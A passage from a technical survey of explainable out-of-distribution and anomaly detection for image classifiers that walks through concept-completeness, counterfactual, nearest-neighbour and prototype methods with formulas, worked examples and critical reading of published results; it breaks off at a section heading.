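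$$v_C(x)=\phi(x)\,C$$

Next, a small neural network $g$ tries to recover the original features from the concept scores alone:

$$\hat\phi(x)=g\big(v_C(x)\big)$$

Finally, the rest of the classifier and the detector run on $\hat\phi(x)$ instead of $\phi(x)$, with their settings unchanged. This gives a second detector, the concept version, whose scores can be compared with the original's. If the scores match, the concepts contain everything the detector needed. The method doesn't require access to the detector's formula, so it can be applied to many detectors.

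### Detection completeness

Detection completeness is the share of the detector's above-chance AUROC that the concept version keeps:

$$\eta(C)=\frac{\sup_{g}\,\text{AUROC}(h\circ\hat\phi)-0.5}{\text{AUROC}(h\circ\phi)-0.5}$$

The $\sup_g$ means that completeness is measured with the best available reconstruction network. Suppose the original detector's AUROC is 0.90 and completeness is 0.96. The original is 0.40 above chance, and the concept version keeps 96% of that, so its AUROC is 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.40 = 0.884. Completeness can exceed 1 because passing the features through concepts may remove noise.

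Choi and colleagues adapted this measure from classification completeness, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2020 for explaining classifiers. Classification completeness has the same form, but it uses accuracy instead of AUROC and the accuracy of random guessing among the classes instead of 0.5.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can make different decisions. Suppose a detector gives two ID images the scores 4 and 2, and two OOD images the scores 3 and 1. It ranks the ID image higher in three of the four ID-OOD pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75. The concept version gives the same ID images the scores 2 and 4, and the same OOD images the scores 1 and 3. Its AUROC is also 0.75 and completeness is 1, but with a threshold of 2.5 the two detectors disagree about all four images.

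Choi and colleagues therefore penalise the squared difference between the two scores on each input, averaged over ID images and over OOD images:

$$J_{\text{mse}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big(S^{\text{con}}(x)-S(x)\big)^2+\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\big(S^{\text{con}}(x)-S(x)\big)^2$$

In the example every score is off by 2, so the penalty is 4 + 4 = 8. It would be zero only if the concept version gave every image its original score.

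### Learning concepts that separate

Concepts can reproduce a detector's scores and still be little help to a person, if accepted and flagged images look alike on each one. Choi and colleagues therefore also measure concept separability. For each image they keep the largest absolute score that each concept reaches on any patch. They then sort the images by what the detector decided, right or wrong, and compute the mean concept scores of the accepted images ($\mu_{\text{in}}$) and of the flagged ones ($\mu_{\text{out}}$). The matrix $S_w$ adds up how far images lie from the mean of their own group:

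$$J_{\text{sep}}=(\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}})^\top S_w^{-1}(\mu_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{in}})$$

With a single concept, means of 3 and 1 and a scatter of 2 give a separability of $(3-1)^2/2=2$. If the scatter rises to 8, separability falls to 0.5.

The full learning objective looks for the concepts $C$ and the network $g$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log h_y(\hat\phi(x))\big]+\lambda_{\text{expl}}R_{\text{expl}}-\lambda_{\text{mse}}J_{\text{mse}}-\lambda_{\text{norm}}J_{\text{norm}}+\lambda_{\text{sep}}J_{\text{sep}}$$

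- The first term rewards the concept version of the classifier for giving the correct class $y$ a high probability.
- $R_{\text{expl}}$ rewards concepts whose closest image patches resemble each other, and discourages concepts that duplicate one another.
- $J_{\text{mse}}$ is the difference in detection scores described above.
- $J_{\text{norm}}$ is the average squared distance between the original and reconstructed features of ID images.
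- $J_{\text{sep}}$ is separability.

The $\lambda$ weights set how much each term counts. The first two terms alone make up Yeh and colleagues' method, which learns concepts for the classifier but not for the detector.

### From concepts to an explanation

To find out which concepts matter most, Choi and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the $m$ concepts and the result is $\eta^j$, detection completeness for images that the concept version assigns to class $j$:

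$$\text{SHAP}_j(c_i)=\sum_{C'\subseteq C\setminus\{c_i\}}\frac{\eta^j(C'\cup\{c_i\})-\eta^j(C')}{m\binom{m-1}{|C'|}}$$

The formula averages how much completeness rises when concept $c_i$ joins a set $C'$ of other concepts. Suppose that "fur" alone gives a completeness of 0.6, "oval face" alone gives 0.5, and the two together give 0.9. "Fur" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. "Oval face" adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.4. The two values sum to 0.9, the completeness of both concepts together. With 100 concepts, each value involves $2^{99}$ subsets, which is too many to compute in practice without sampling.

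The Shapley value ranks concepts for a whole class. To explain a single decision, Choi and colleagues plot the image's scores on the top concepts beside the average scores of normal ID images of that class. For images classified as collies, the top two concepts looked like furry dog skin and an oval dog face. The energy detector wrongly accepted one OOD photograph, and the plot showed that the photograph scored as high for fur as real collies do. The photograph did show something furry, so Choi and colleagues call the mistake understandable. In another case, the classifier mistook a horse, an ID animal, for a collie, and the detector flagged it as OOD. The horse's scores did not fit the collie pattern. Choi and colleagues suggest adding more varied horses to the training data, and report that such classifier errors are the most common reason for detection errors.

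These plots show the user features that a person may recognise, but they do not provide an interpretable rule. The concept scores reach the detector through two neural networks, $g$ and $h$, so the user can see that the fur score was high but cannot work out how much it raised the detector's score. The method produces only numbered directions, which people name by looking at the highest-scoring patches.

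### Results on five detectors

Choi and colleagues tested the method on Animals with Attributes, a dataset of 50 animal classes, with an Inception-V3 network that classified 92% of the test images correctly. They explained five detectors: maximum softmax probability, energy, Mahalanobis distance, ODIN (which slightly changes each image and rescales the logits before taking the softmax) and Generalized ODIN. The table gives detection completeness when the OOD data are photographs of places. "Fidelity terms" are $J_{\text{mse}}$ and $J_{\text{norm}}$.

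| Detector | Classifier's concepts | With fidelity terms | With separability only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.774 | 0.947 | 0.814 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.951 | 0.899 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.951 | 0.859 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.965 | 0.779 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.715 | 0.950 | 0.880 | 0.961 |

Concepts learned for the classifier alone kept 98% to 99% of its above-chance accuracy, but only 67% to 77% of the detectors' above-chance AUROC. This gap is expected because classification stays correct after the reconstruction as long as the right class still has the highest logit, whereas the energy score depends on the size of every logit. An explanation that works for the classifier can therefore explain the attached detector poorly.

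The full method raised completeness to between 0.94 and 0.97, and the more complicated detectors did no worse than the simple ones. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.961 and maximum softmax probability 0.960. But the full method needed more concepts to do this. In the collie example, 100 concepts remained after Choi and colleagues removed near-duplicates, compared with 44 for the classifier-only method. In another example, the counts were 78 and 53. Completeness is measured over the whole set of concepts, so a user who sees only the top five sees a small part of it.

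The last column also gives a small, direct test of the trade-off, because the separability term exists only to make explanations clearer. Adding it to the fidelity terms raised completeness for four of the five detectors, so clearer concepts don't always make the copy of the detector worse. Completeness fell only for energy, from 0.965 to 0.943, which would be a loss of about 0.009 in AUROC for a detector with an original AUROC of 0.90. The pattern was the same with two further OOD datasets, one of scenes and one of textures.

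These differences are small, and the confidence intervals account only for the choice of test images, so some of the changes could come from randomness in training. The weight on $J_{\text{mse}}$ also varied from 0.1 for Mahalanobis distance to $10^8$ for ODIN, to suit the scale of each detector's scores. Energy may have done worse because of the balance of the weights rather than the energy score itself.

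Giving separability too much weight does cause harm. With the fidelity terms switched off and energy as the detector, Choi and colleagues found that large separability weights lowered both completeness and coherency, which measures how closely a concept's best-matching patches align with it. At a weight of 75, coherency fell to 0.768. Since they display only patches that score above 0.8, few examples were left to show what each concept meant. Two aspects of interpretability conflicted here, because the concepts that best separated accepted from flagged images were harder to recognise.

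The evidence that the two detectors agree on individual images is weaker. Choi and colleagues plotted the distributions of the original and reconstructed scores, which matched much better under their method than under Yeh and colleagues'. But in the four-image example above, the distributions match perfectly even though the detectors disagree on every image. Counting the images on which both detectors make the same decision would show how often they agree, but neither completeness nor the plots provide that count.

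### Auxiliary data and linear concepts

Both $J_{\text{mse}}$ and $J_{\text{sep}}$ require OOD images during training. Detectors can often do without such images, so an explanation may need data that its detector does not. Choi and colleagues used 30,000 everyday photographs from MSCOCO, after checking that none showed any of the 50 animals. They also tried replacing these photographs with distorted copies of the animal pictures. For the energy detector, this barely changed completeness on places (from 0.943 to 0.940) but lowered classification completeness from 0.980 to 0.955. They did not repeat the test for the other detectors.

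The OOD test sets contained places, scenes and textures, which hardly resemble animals, so the results concern far-OOD inputs. An unfamiliar species of dog would share fur and an oval face with a collie, and the same concepts might not explain why a detector flagged it. Completeness is also less stable when detection is poor. A 0.02 drop in AUROC gives a completeness of 0.96 if the original AUROC was 0.95, but only 0.80 if it was 0.60.

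The method assumes that concepts are linear, meaning that each recognisable property corresponds to one direction in feature space, but a network need not store properties that way. Suppose a network represents a texture by making the pair of features $(u,v)$ large in any direction. Then no single direction corresponds to the texture. Patches at (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have the texture, but the direction (1, 0) gives the first a score of 3 and the second a score of 0.

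Completeness could be high despite this problem. Given scores for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), the network $g$ can combine them to recover the texture, so the concept version would work well even though neither direction means anything on its own. High completeness shows only that the directions together contain enough information for the detector. Whether each direction is a concept in a human sense depends on coherency and on what people see in the patches.

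### Changing the image until the detector accepts it

A user may find an altered picture easier to understand than a list of concept scores. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) trained a generator network to turn a flagged image into a similar one that the detector accepts. This counterfactual image plays no part in the detector's decision, unlike the counterfactuals in Stoica and colleagues' detector.

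Liznerski and colleagues studied anomaly detection, a close relative of OOD detection in which a detector learns what normal images look like and flags the rest. A high anomaly score means an image is abnormal, the reverse of the scores used so far. In most of their experiments, one or two classes of a standard dataset counted as normal and the other classes as anomalies, so these experiments tested semantic shift.

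The generator receives an image, a target anomaly score, and a number that selects one of two ways of changing it. Its training combines several demands:

- The result should look real to a second network that tries to spot generated images.
- The detector should give the result the target score.
- An image that already has the target score should stay as it is.
- The generator should be able to undo its own change.
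- A third network should be able to tell which of the two ways produced the change.

In one experiment with coloured handwritten digits, normal images were red digits of any kind and the digit 1 in any colour. A green 7 was abnormal because it was neither red nor a 1. The generator produced one counterfactual by erasing the bar of the 7, leaving a green 1, and another by colouring the 7 red. A heatmap highlighted the bar but could not show that the colour mattered.

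Detection was harder on natural photographs. The table gives three detectors' results on CIFAR-10, averaged over runs that each treated one of the ten classes as normal. Hypersphere classification and the binary classifier learned from normal images and a varied collection of other images, a practice called outlier exposure. Deep SVDD, which maps normal images close to a central point, learned only from normal images.

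| Measure | Binary classifier | Hypersphere classification | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's AUROC | 96.0% | 95.9% | 55.4% |
| AUROC for telling counterfactuals from normal images | 47.5% | 49.9% | 54.6% |
| Detector's AUROC after retraining on counterfactuals | 59.0% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Distance from normal images, as a share of the anomalies' distance | 116% | 300% | 116% |

The second row shows that the detectors could hardly distinguish the counterfactuals from normal images, as the generator was trained to achieve. For the third row, Liznerski and colleagues ran a harder test by training a new detector on counterfactuals instead of real normal images. They count any result above 50% as evidence that the counterfactuals are usable, but the fall from 96.0% to 59.0% suggests that the pictures lacked most of what makes a ship look like a ship. On traffic signs, the binary classifier's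 score fell only from 94.3% to 90.1%, so the method did much better where images are simple.

The oddest result came from hypersphere classification, which classified its counterfactuals as normal even though, by a standard measure of image statistics, they were three times as far from normal images as the anomalies were. The generator may have exploited a weakness in the detector, or the detector may accept many images that no person would call normal. In the second case, a strange-looking counterfactual is faithful to the detector's behavior, and a more realistic one would hide the detector's flaw.

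Deep SVDD had both the worst detection and the worst explanations. Its generator often just reproduced the anomaly, because the detector had already given that image a low anomaly score and nothing needed to change. Liznerski and colleagues conclude that the quality of a counterfactual depends on the quality of the detector, so the two improve together instead of trading off. However, the comparison is confounded because the generators for the two better detectors also trained on the outlier-exposure images, and so had seen more kinds of picture.

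The method also exposed a flaw in a detector. Liznerski and colleagues trained a classifier on the coloured digits with only blue anomalies as examples. Its AUROC was 75%, compared with 98% with outlier exposure. The generator made sensible counterfactuals for a blue zero but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight, which suggested that the classifier had learned to treat blue as the sign of an anomaly.

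### Repairing a defect

Counterfactuals suit factory inspection well because a defect often occupies one small area. *AR-Pro* (Ji, Xue and colleagues, 2024) repairs that area with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many steps. At each step, it copies back the parts of the image that the detector marked as normal and steers the result towards a lower anomaly score. A good repair should lower the scores of the whole image and the defective area, while leaving the rest of the image looking the same and without raising its score much.

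To compare areas in this way, the detector's score has to be a sum of separate scores for the parts of the input, plus an optional overall term $\beta$:

$$s(x)=\alpha_1(x)+\dots+\alpha_n(x)+\beta(x)$$

Reconstruction error, the difference between an image and a network's attempt to copy it, divides into pixel scores because it is the sum of the errors at each pixel. Energy and k-NN distance do not, since they use features that mix information from the whole image. Semantic shift is a further obstacle because a photograph of a dog in a set of ships has no defect to repair.

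On photographs of manufactured goods and records from industrial sensors, detectors accepted 99% of the repairs. This mostly confirms that the procedure works as intended, because the procedure lowers the same score that the test checks. On most kinds of product, ordinary diffusion already produced images that passed, but the guided version preserved the original better. Ordinary diffusion turned one circuit board around and removed the printed label from another, and either change could mislead an inspector about what was wrong.

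### Explaining low confidence in words

Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, tested whether counterfactuals help identify what is wrong with an image. Their score multiplies maximum softmax probability by an estimated probability that the image is ID. The estimate comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then rebuilds an image, and rebuilds unfamiliar images poorly. They used simulated pictures of the Moon and photographs of German speed-limit signs. In each dataset, 600 images had a known problem: an unfamiliar object, or unusual brightness, contrast, saturation, noise or pixelation.

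They compared five ways of making a counterfactual. Adjusting pixels directly until the score rose gave pictures that looked almost identical to the originals. These often had strange artefacts, and the real problem was still there. Adjusting the autoencoder's compressed version of the image and then rebuilding it succeeded for 98% of the Moon pictures and all of the signs. This gave more realistic pictures and often removed the astronaut or the noise that had caused the low score, but it changed the originals much more. The smallest change that makes a detector accept an image may therefore be a poor guide to what a person would call the cause of the low score.

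Pohland and Tomlin then asked a language model, the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, to name the problem in each image. It was right for 19% of images in both datasets without a counterfactual, and adding one raised this to between 35% and 37% for the Moon pictures and between 29% and 31% for the signs. Most of the gain came from noisy images, and accuracy on the noisy Moon pictures rose from 6% to at least 73%. Only one of the sign problems counts as OOD by the usual convention, a 20 km/h limit that the classifier had never seen. The language model identified it in 2% of cases without a counterfactual and in at most 1% with one.

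Fine-tuning the language model on a few thousand images paired with correct explanations raised its accuracy to 98% or more, even without counterfactuals. But a model that sees only the original image has no information about how the detector reached its decision. It would give the same explanation whatever the detector's reason was, so it can correctly identify a problem with the image that isn't why the detector flagged it.

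### When the generator creates the effect

Counterfactual methods all rely on a generator, which can distort the result. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) starts from this risk and studies finished detectors that look for crimes and accidents in surveillance video. Its method represents each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, such as police officers, an arrest and a restrained suspect. It removes some of these items, regenerates the video's features from the reduced graph, and measures how much worse the detector becomes at ranking abnormal moments above normal ones.

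Removing the chains that lead to an outcome lowered the AUROC of six detectors by 4.2 to 6.8 points. Regenerating the features with nothing removed lowered it by at most 0.3 points. Removing the same number of items at random changed it by between −1.5 and 1.1 points, even though this altered the features about as much. The detectors therefore seemed to respond to what was removed, not just to how much the features changed.

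D'Amicantonio and Bondarev then trained a second generator to produce different output when outcome chains were missing. With this generator, removing the chains did clearly more damage than random removal for only one of the six detectors, and clearly less for two. The detectors were reacting to distorted features, and a researcher without the random control could have mistaken the large drops for an explanation.

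Their preferred version doesn't train the generator this way but keeps a similar goal in the network that encodes the graph. When they took out that goal, removing outcome chains had no more effect than removing random items. They think the goal makes the intervention precise. A sceptic could reply that part of the contrast still comes from training, since the encoder learned to react to missing chains in abnormal videos and to ignore them in normal ones.

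The graphs are uncertain too. When three vision-language models described the same videos, the resulting graphs matched fairly well on the items but poorly on the links between them, so which items belong to an outcome chain depends partly on the model used. The method also describes a detector's behaviour over a whole dataset, and cannot explain to an operator why a particular video raised an alarm.

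## Detectors that explain by neighbours, counterfactuals and prototypes

An explanation added afterwards may not describe what the detector computed. A detector reduces this risk if it scores an input by comparing it with something a person can look at, such as a training image, and shows the user that comparison. Chong and colleagues' prototype networks do this, but they need special training. Three other detectors do it with an existing classifier. How faithful their explanations are depends largely on how much of the comparison they show the user.

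### Testing the distances to neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour distance of 0.3 may be ordinary in a class whose images vary a lot and extreme in a class whose images look alike. STOOD-X, by Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera, accounts for this by comparing a new image's distances with those of its neighbours.

1. The classifier predicts a class for the new image and produces its feature vector.
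2. The detector finds the $K$ closest training images of that class by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two feature vectors and ignores their lengths.
3. For each of these neighbours, it finds the distances to that neighbour's own $K$ nearest neighbours.
4. A Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test checks whether the new image's distances tend to be larger than the neighbours' distances. The p-value of the test is the score.

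The test counts pairs, as AUROC does. Suppose $K=2$ and a new image lies 0.30 and 0.50 from its two nearest neighbours, while those neighbours lie 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40 from theirs. The new image's distance is larger in seven of the eight pairs. There are 15 ways to divide the six distances into a group of two and a group of four, and only two give a count of seven or more, so the p-value is 2/15, or 0.13. Because the test uses only the order of the distances, it doesn't require them to follow any particular distribution.

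Luengo and Herrera present the p-value as the percentage chance that the image belongs to the training distribution, but a p-value does not measure that. A p-value of 2% means that distances this large would arise 2% of the time if the image were an ordinary member of its class and the distances were independent. The chance that the image is ID also depends on how common OOD images are. The distances are not independent, because all $K$ are measured from the same image, so a familiar image that sits slightly apart from the rest of its class can get a p-value near zero. The score can still rank images well, even though its percentages can't be taken literally.

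The choice of $K$ matters a great deal. The table shows some of the results on ImageNet with a vision transformer.

| $K$ | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 72.3% | 74.8% | 4 s |
| 36 | 76.5% | 80.8% | 5 s |
| 144 | 80.2% | 88.4% | 10 s |
| 500 | 81.7% | 91.2% | 30 s |
| 5,000 | 81.9% | 92.2% | 269 s |

Luengo and Herrera chose $K=500$ to balance accuracy and speed. They compared STOOD-X with eleven other post-hoc detectors on the OpenOOD benchmark, and the next table gives the near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. CombOOD combines k-NN distance with relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant of Mahalanobis distance.

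| Training data, backbone | STOOD-X (near / far) | k-NN (near / far) | Best rival, near-OOD | Best rival, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.5 / 92.0 | 90.7 / 93.1 | k-NN, 90.7 | ViM, 93.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.4 / 81.2 | 80.2 / 82.3 | Temperature scaling, 80.9 | CombOOD, 82.9 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 82.2 / 90.5 | 81.8 / 93.5 | Temperature scaling, 85.1 | Temperature scaling, 94.3 |
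| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.7 / 85.3 | 70.1 / 88.6 | Relative Mahalanobis, 80.6 | Mahalanobis, 93.5 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 81.9 / 92.2 | 74.1 / 90.8 | Relative Mahalanobis, 80.1 | ViM, 92.8 |

STOOD-X came first in one of the ten comparisons, near-OOD detection with the vision transformer. It beat plain k-NN distance in four of the five near-OOD comparisons but only one of the five far-OOD ones. It usually scored only a few points below the best method, which was different in nearly every comparison.

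Some of these figures need caution. The vision transformer's far-OOD result, 92.2%, is a point higher than any result the preprint gives for $K=500$ and almost identical to the one for $K=5{,}000$. STOOD-X would still lead on near-OOD inputs with the $K=500$ figure. On ResNet-50, ASH and ReAct scored between 30% and 37%, far below chance, although both had done well on ImageNet in their developers' own tests. The network's weights probably suited them badly, so a lead over them here means little. The journal version, *STOOD-X* (Sevillano García, Luengo Martín and Herrera Triguero, 2026), is by the same three researchers under fuller surnames and also describes the detector as competitive, particularly in complex settings.

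Luengo and Herrera also tried computing the distances from only the most important features. Keeping one feature in eight lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points for near-OOD inputs and 2.7 for far-OOD ones. On ImageNet, it lowered ResNet-50's AUROC by at most 0.3 points and slightly raised the vision transformer's. The discarded features were evidently useful on CIFAR-10 but mostly noise on ImageNet. Luengo and Herrera chose the share of features to keep for each network using its near-OOD test results, which makes STOOD-X look better, but by less than 0.2 points.

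### What the user sees of the 500 neighbours

To explain a decision, STOOD-X shows the new image beside two of its nearest neighbours. For the three features most present in the neighbours, it adds heatmaps of where each feature appears in all three pictures. In one example, an ID photograph of a man holding a tench (a fish) got a score of 52%. The first feature marked the fish, the second the man's head, and the third the background. Luengo and Herrera conclude that the classifier had learned to expect a person holding the fish.

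In the other example, the classifier labelled an OOD picture a fox, and the detector gave it a score of 2%. A feature that normally marks a fox's face had marked a stone in the middle of the picture. Another feature marked stones in the background, which also appeared in the neighbours' pictures. This information would help a developer find out why the classifier chose the label "fox".

The two displayed neighbours explain the score less well, because they are only two of the 500 that produced it. The sweep over $K$ suggests that two neighbours alone would detect poorly, since even nine gave an AUROC in the low seventies. A k-NN detector, by contrast, can display the single neighbour that determined its score.

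The display also omits the neighbours' own distances, although the p-value depends on whether the new image's distances are large compared with them. A user who sees two neighbours can judge how similar they look to the new image, but not whether that degree of similarity is normal for the class. Showing each neighbour with its own closest neighbour, and printing the distances, would show more of what the detector computed. The heatmaps don't provide this comparison, because they show where a feature appears and not how much it added to the distances.

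For STOOD-X, accuracy conflicts with explanation even though the rule stays simple, because raising $K$ improves detection but shrinks the share of the evidence that a person can look at.

### Distance to the nearest change of class

Stoica and colleagues build on the observation that OOD inputs tend to lie close to the boundaries between classes, where a small change would alter the classifier's answer. For every class except the predicted one, $\hat y$, their detector finds a counterfactual in that class. The score is the average distance to these counterfactuals, divided by the input's distance from the training mean $\mu$:

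$$S_{\text{CF}}(x)=\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat y}\frac{\lVert \text{CF}(x,c)-x\rVert_2}{\lVert x-\mu\rVert_2}$$

Suppose there are three classes and an image lies 10 units from the mean. If its two counterfactuals are 3 and 5 units away, it scores (3/10 + 5/10)/2 = 0.4. If both are 2 units away, it scores 0.2 and looks more OOD. Being closer to the wrong classes therefore makes an input look more OOD, the reverse of k-NN detection.

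Searching for counterfactuals among pixels is slow, so Stoica and colleagues moved the calculation to the penultimate layer. They replaced $x$ with the feature vector $h$ and $\mu$ with the mean feature vector of the training set. These vectors are shorter, and the resulting scores separated ID from OOD inputs better.

The counterfactuals came from two methods. Nearest-neighbour counterfactual explanation (NNCE) takes the closest training example that the classifier assigns to the target class. NICE starts from that example and copies its feature values into the new input's vector, trying different combinations to find a closer point that still changes the class. On CIFAR-10, the average score of ID images was 0.32 with NNCE and 0.14 with NICE, so NICE found closer counterfactuals. Photographs of house numbers scored 0.19 with NNCE and 0.07 with NICE.

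The detector did about as well as other detectors on CIFAR-10. Over four OOD datasets, NICE averaged an AUROC of 93.5% and NNCE 91.3%, compared with 93.4% for ViM and 93.2% for fDBD, an earlier detector that quickly approximates the distance to class boundaries. Stoica and colleagues report an average of 89.24% for k-NN, but their four k-NN results average 93.07%, so k-NN also did about as well. The counterfactual score was much better than the others on house numbers (98.7%) and worse than most on scenes (86.8%).

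On ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, NNCE had an average AUROC of 92.6% and fDBD 90.2%. Most of that lead comes from one OOD dataset, OpenImage-O, where NNCE reached 99.6% and fDBD 91.7%. On the other three datasets, NNCE averaged 90.2% and fDBD 89.7%, and fDBD had the lower FPR95 on all three. Both scored about 80.5% on SSB-hard, the hardest dataset. The AUROC comparison is safer than the FPR95 one because Stoica and colleagues ran the rival detectors with code from OpenOOD, whose definition of FPR95 is the reverse of their own.

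### The 14-point lead on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, by contrast, NNCE averaged an AUROC of 97.1%, while the best rival, k-NN, averaged 82.9%. All eight rivals did worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, most of them by 7 points or more, while both versions of the counterfactual score did better. On house numbers, NNCE had an AUROC of 99.99%.

Stoica and colleagues suggest that a hundred classes make the score more precise by giving it more boundaries to measure. Their runtime test is evidence against this, because measuring the distance to only the 25 most probable classes still gave an AUROC of 96.9%, about 0.2 points lower than with all the boundaries. The lead was also only two points on ImageNet-200, which has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100. Perhaps 25 boundaries are enough and CIFAR-10's nine are too few, but that wouldn't explain the modest result on ImageNet-200.

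Their other suggestion is that NNCE leads because it measures distance more accurately than fDBD, which only approximates the boundary and scored 82.0%. But NNCE's estimate is also coarse, because it measures the distance to a training example on the far side of the boundary, and that example can lie well beyond it. NICE finds closer points, so it should have done better than NNCE if accuracy explained the lead, but it did worse on CIFAR-100, at 95.3%.

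That leaves the lead unexplained. Besides the error in the k-NN average, the text also mistakenly compares the CIFAR-100 result on house numbers with ViM's CIFAR-10 figure of 94.58%, when ViM's CIFAR-100 figure is 82.87%. None of this shows that the 97.1% is wrong, but it differs too much from the results on the other two benchmarks to be evidence that interpretable detectors outperform opaque ones, unless an independent replication supports it.

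### Are the examples shown the ones that were scored?

To explain a decision, the detector shows two kinds of training images. Nearest like neighbours are the closest images from the predicted class, and nearest unlike neighbours are the closest from each of the other classes. Stoica and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5, with 6 to 9 as OOD inputs. The network classified an 8 as a 3, but the 8 lay closer to some 2s than to any 3 and resembled none of the retrieved images. In a second example, the network classified an oddly written 5 as a 0, but the closest images were other 5s. A user could tell from the retrieved images that the first case was a semantic shift and the second a covariate shift.

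Whether these images produced the score depends on the search method. With NNCE, the counterfactual for each class is a training example, so the closest unlike neighbour from that class is normally the image the detector used to compute the score. The two could differ when the classifier mislabels a training image, because NNCE selects images by predicted class and the display appears to select them by actual class. If the display shows several images per class, only the first in each class affected the score.

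With NICE, the detector scores a feature vector that mixes values from the input and the neighbour. No photograph corresponds to that vector, so the user sees the training image from which the search began. The explanation is therefore less faithful with NICE than with NNCE. NICE was more accurate on CIFAR-10 and NNCE on CIFAR-100, so these results show no consistent trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy.

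Neither method uses the nearest like neighbours in its score. They help the user judge the classifier's answer, but reducing the predicted class to one training image would change the score only through a small effect on the mean. The display also omits the division by $\lVert h-\mu\rVert_2$, which affects every score. On CIFAR-100 the score averages 99 distances, so here too a user would see a small sample of the evidence. Measuring only the 25 most probable classes would reduce this problem and cut the time per image from 8.7 to 2.2 milliseconds, but it would lower AUROC by 0.2 points.

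### Prototypes of how a class is recognised

Training images show a user which pictures the network treats as similar, but not in what respect. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) breaks the comparison down by concept. Each channel of a convolutional layer is a learned pattern detector applied across the whole image, and the paper's method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), treats each channel as a concept. People then name the channels, for example "feather" or "water", by looking at the image patches that matter most to each one.

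PCX does not use the channels' activations directly. It uses their relevance, which is how much each channel contributed to the logit of the predicted class. A flamingo's picture may contain a lot of sky, but if the sky had no effect on the answer "flamingo", its relevance is zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Dreyer and colleagues prefer, starts with the logit and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

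$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

If two units contributed 4 and 2 to a later unit whose relevance is 3, they receive relevances of 2 and 1. PCX sums each channel's relevance over the whole image to get a vector $\nu$ with one entry per concept, then rescales $\nu$ so that the absolute values of its entries sum to 1.

For each class, PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture to the relevance vectors of the training images. A Gaussian mixture is a sum of bell-shaped clouds, each with a weight $\lambda_i$, a mean $\mu_i$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$. Several clouds make sense because a network may recognise a class in several ways, such as flamingos standing in water and flamingos seen close up. Each mean is a prototype, a typical pattern of concept use. The detection score is the log-likelihood of the new image's relevances under the mixture for its predicted class:

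$$S_{\text{PCX}}(x)=\log\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathcal N(\nu;\mu_i,\Sigma_i)$$

The explanation is the difference $\Delta=\nu-\mu_i$ between the new image's relevances $\nu$ and those of the closest prototype, $\mu_i$. Suppose the flamingo prototype has relevances of 0.4 for feathers, 0.4 for red and 0.2 for water, and a new image has 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The differences are 0, −0.2 and +0.2. The user learns that the classifier relied less than usual on red and more than usual on water.

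### How well PCX detects

Dreyer and colleagues compared PCX with three standard scores on three convolutional networks. The table gives AUROC averaged over the networks and four OOD datasets.

| Training data | PCX, likelihood | PCX, plain distance | Energy | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 98.0 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 92.0 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2 | 80.9 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 64.7 |
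| ImageNet, 50 classes | 99.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 95.9 | 84.3 |

PCX was the best detector on CUB-200 and a close second to energy on the other two datasets. Energy's low average on CUB-200 comes from one network, EfficientNet, where it did worse than chance on pictures of scenes. PCX still led on the other two networks, averaging 98.5% to energy's 95.7%. PCX beat maximum softmax probability on all three datasets.

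The OOD images were all far-OOD, mostly scenes, textures and house numbers, plus ImageNet pictures without birds for CUB-200. The ImageNet test used only the first 50 of the 1,000 classes, and four of the five scores exceeded 95%, so it hardly separates the methods.

Dreyer and colleagues used one Gaussian per class for these OOD tests, so the likelihood is essentially a Mahalanobis distance plus a constant for the class. Mixtures therefore explain little of the large gap between PCX and the Mahalanobis baseline. The gap probably comes from PCX's use of relevances instead of activations, though the baseline also shares one covariance matrix among all classes.

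The "plain distance" column tests a simpler rule, which scores an image by its Euclidean distance from the closest prototype, so every difference that the user sees counts equally. The likelihood version weights the differences by how much each concept usually varies and by which concepts usually vary together, so a large bar in the chart may affect the score less than a small one. Dreyer and colleagues show how to include these weights in the explanation, but doing so adds a term for every pair of concepts. The plain rule scored 0.3 points lower than the likelihood version on ImageNet, 0.9 lower on CUB-200 and 6.3 lower on CIFAR-10.

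### Sparse, stable or accurate

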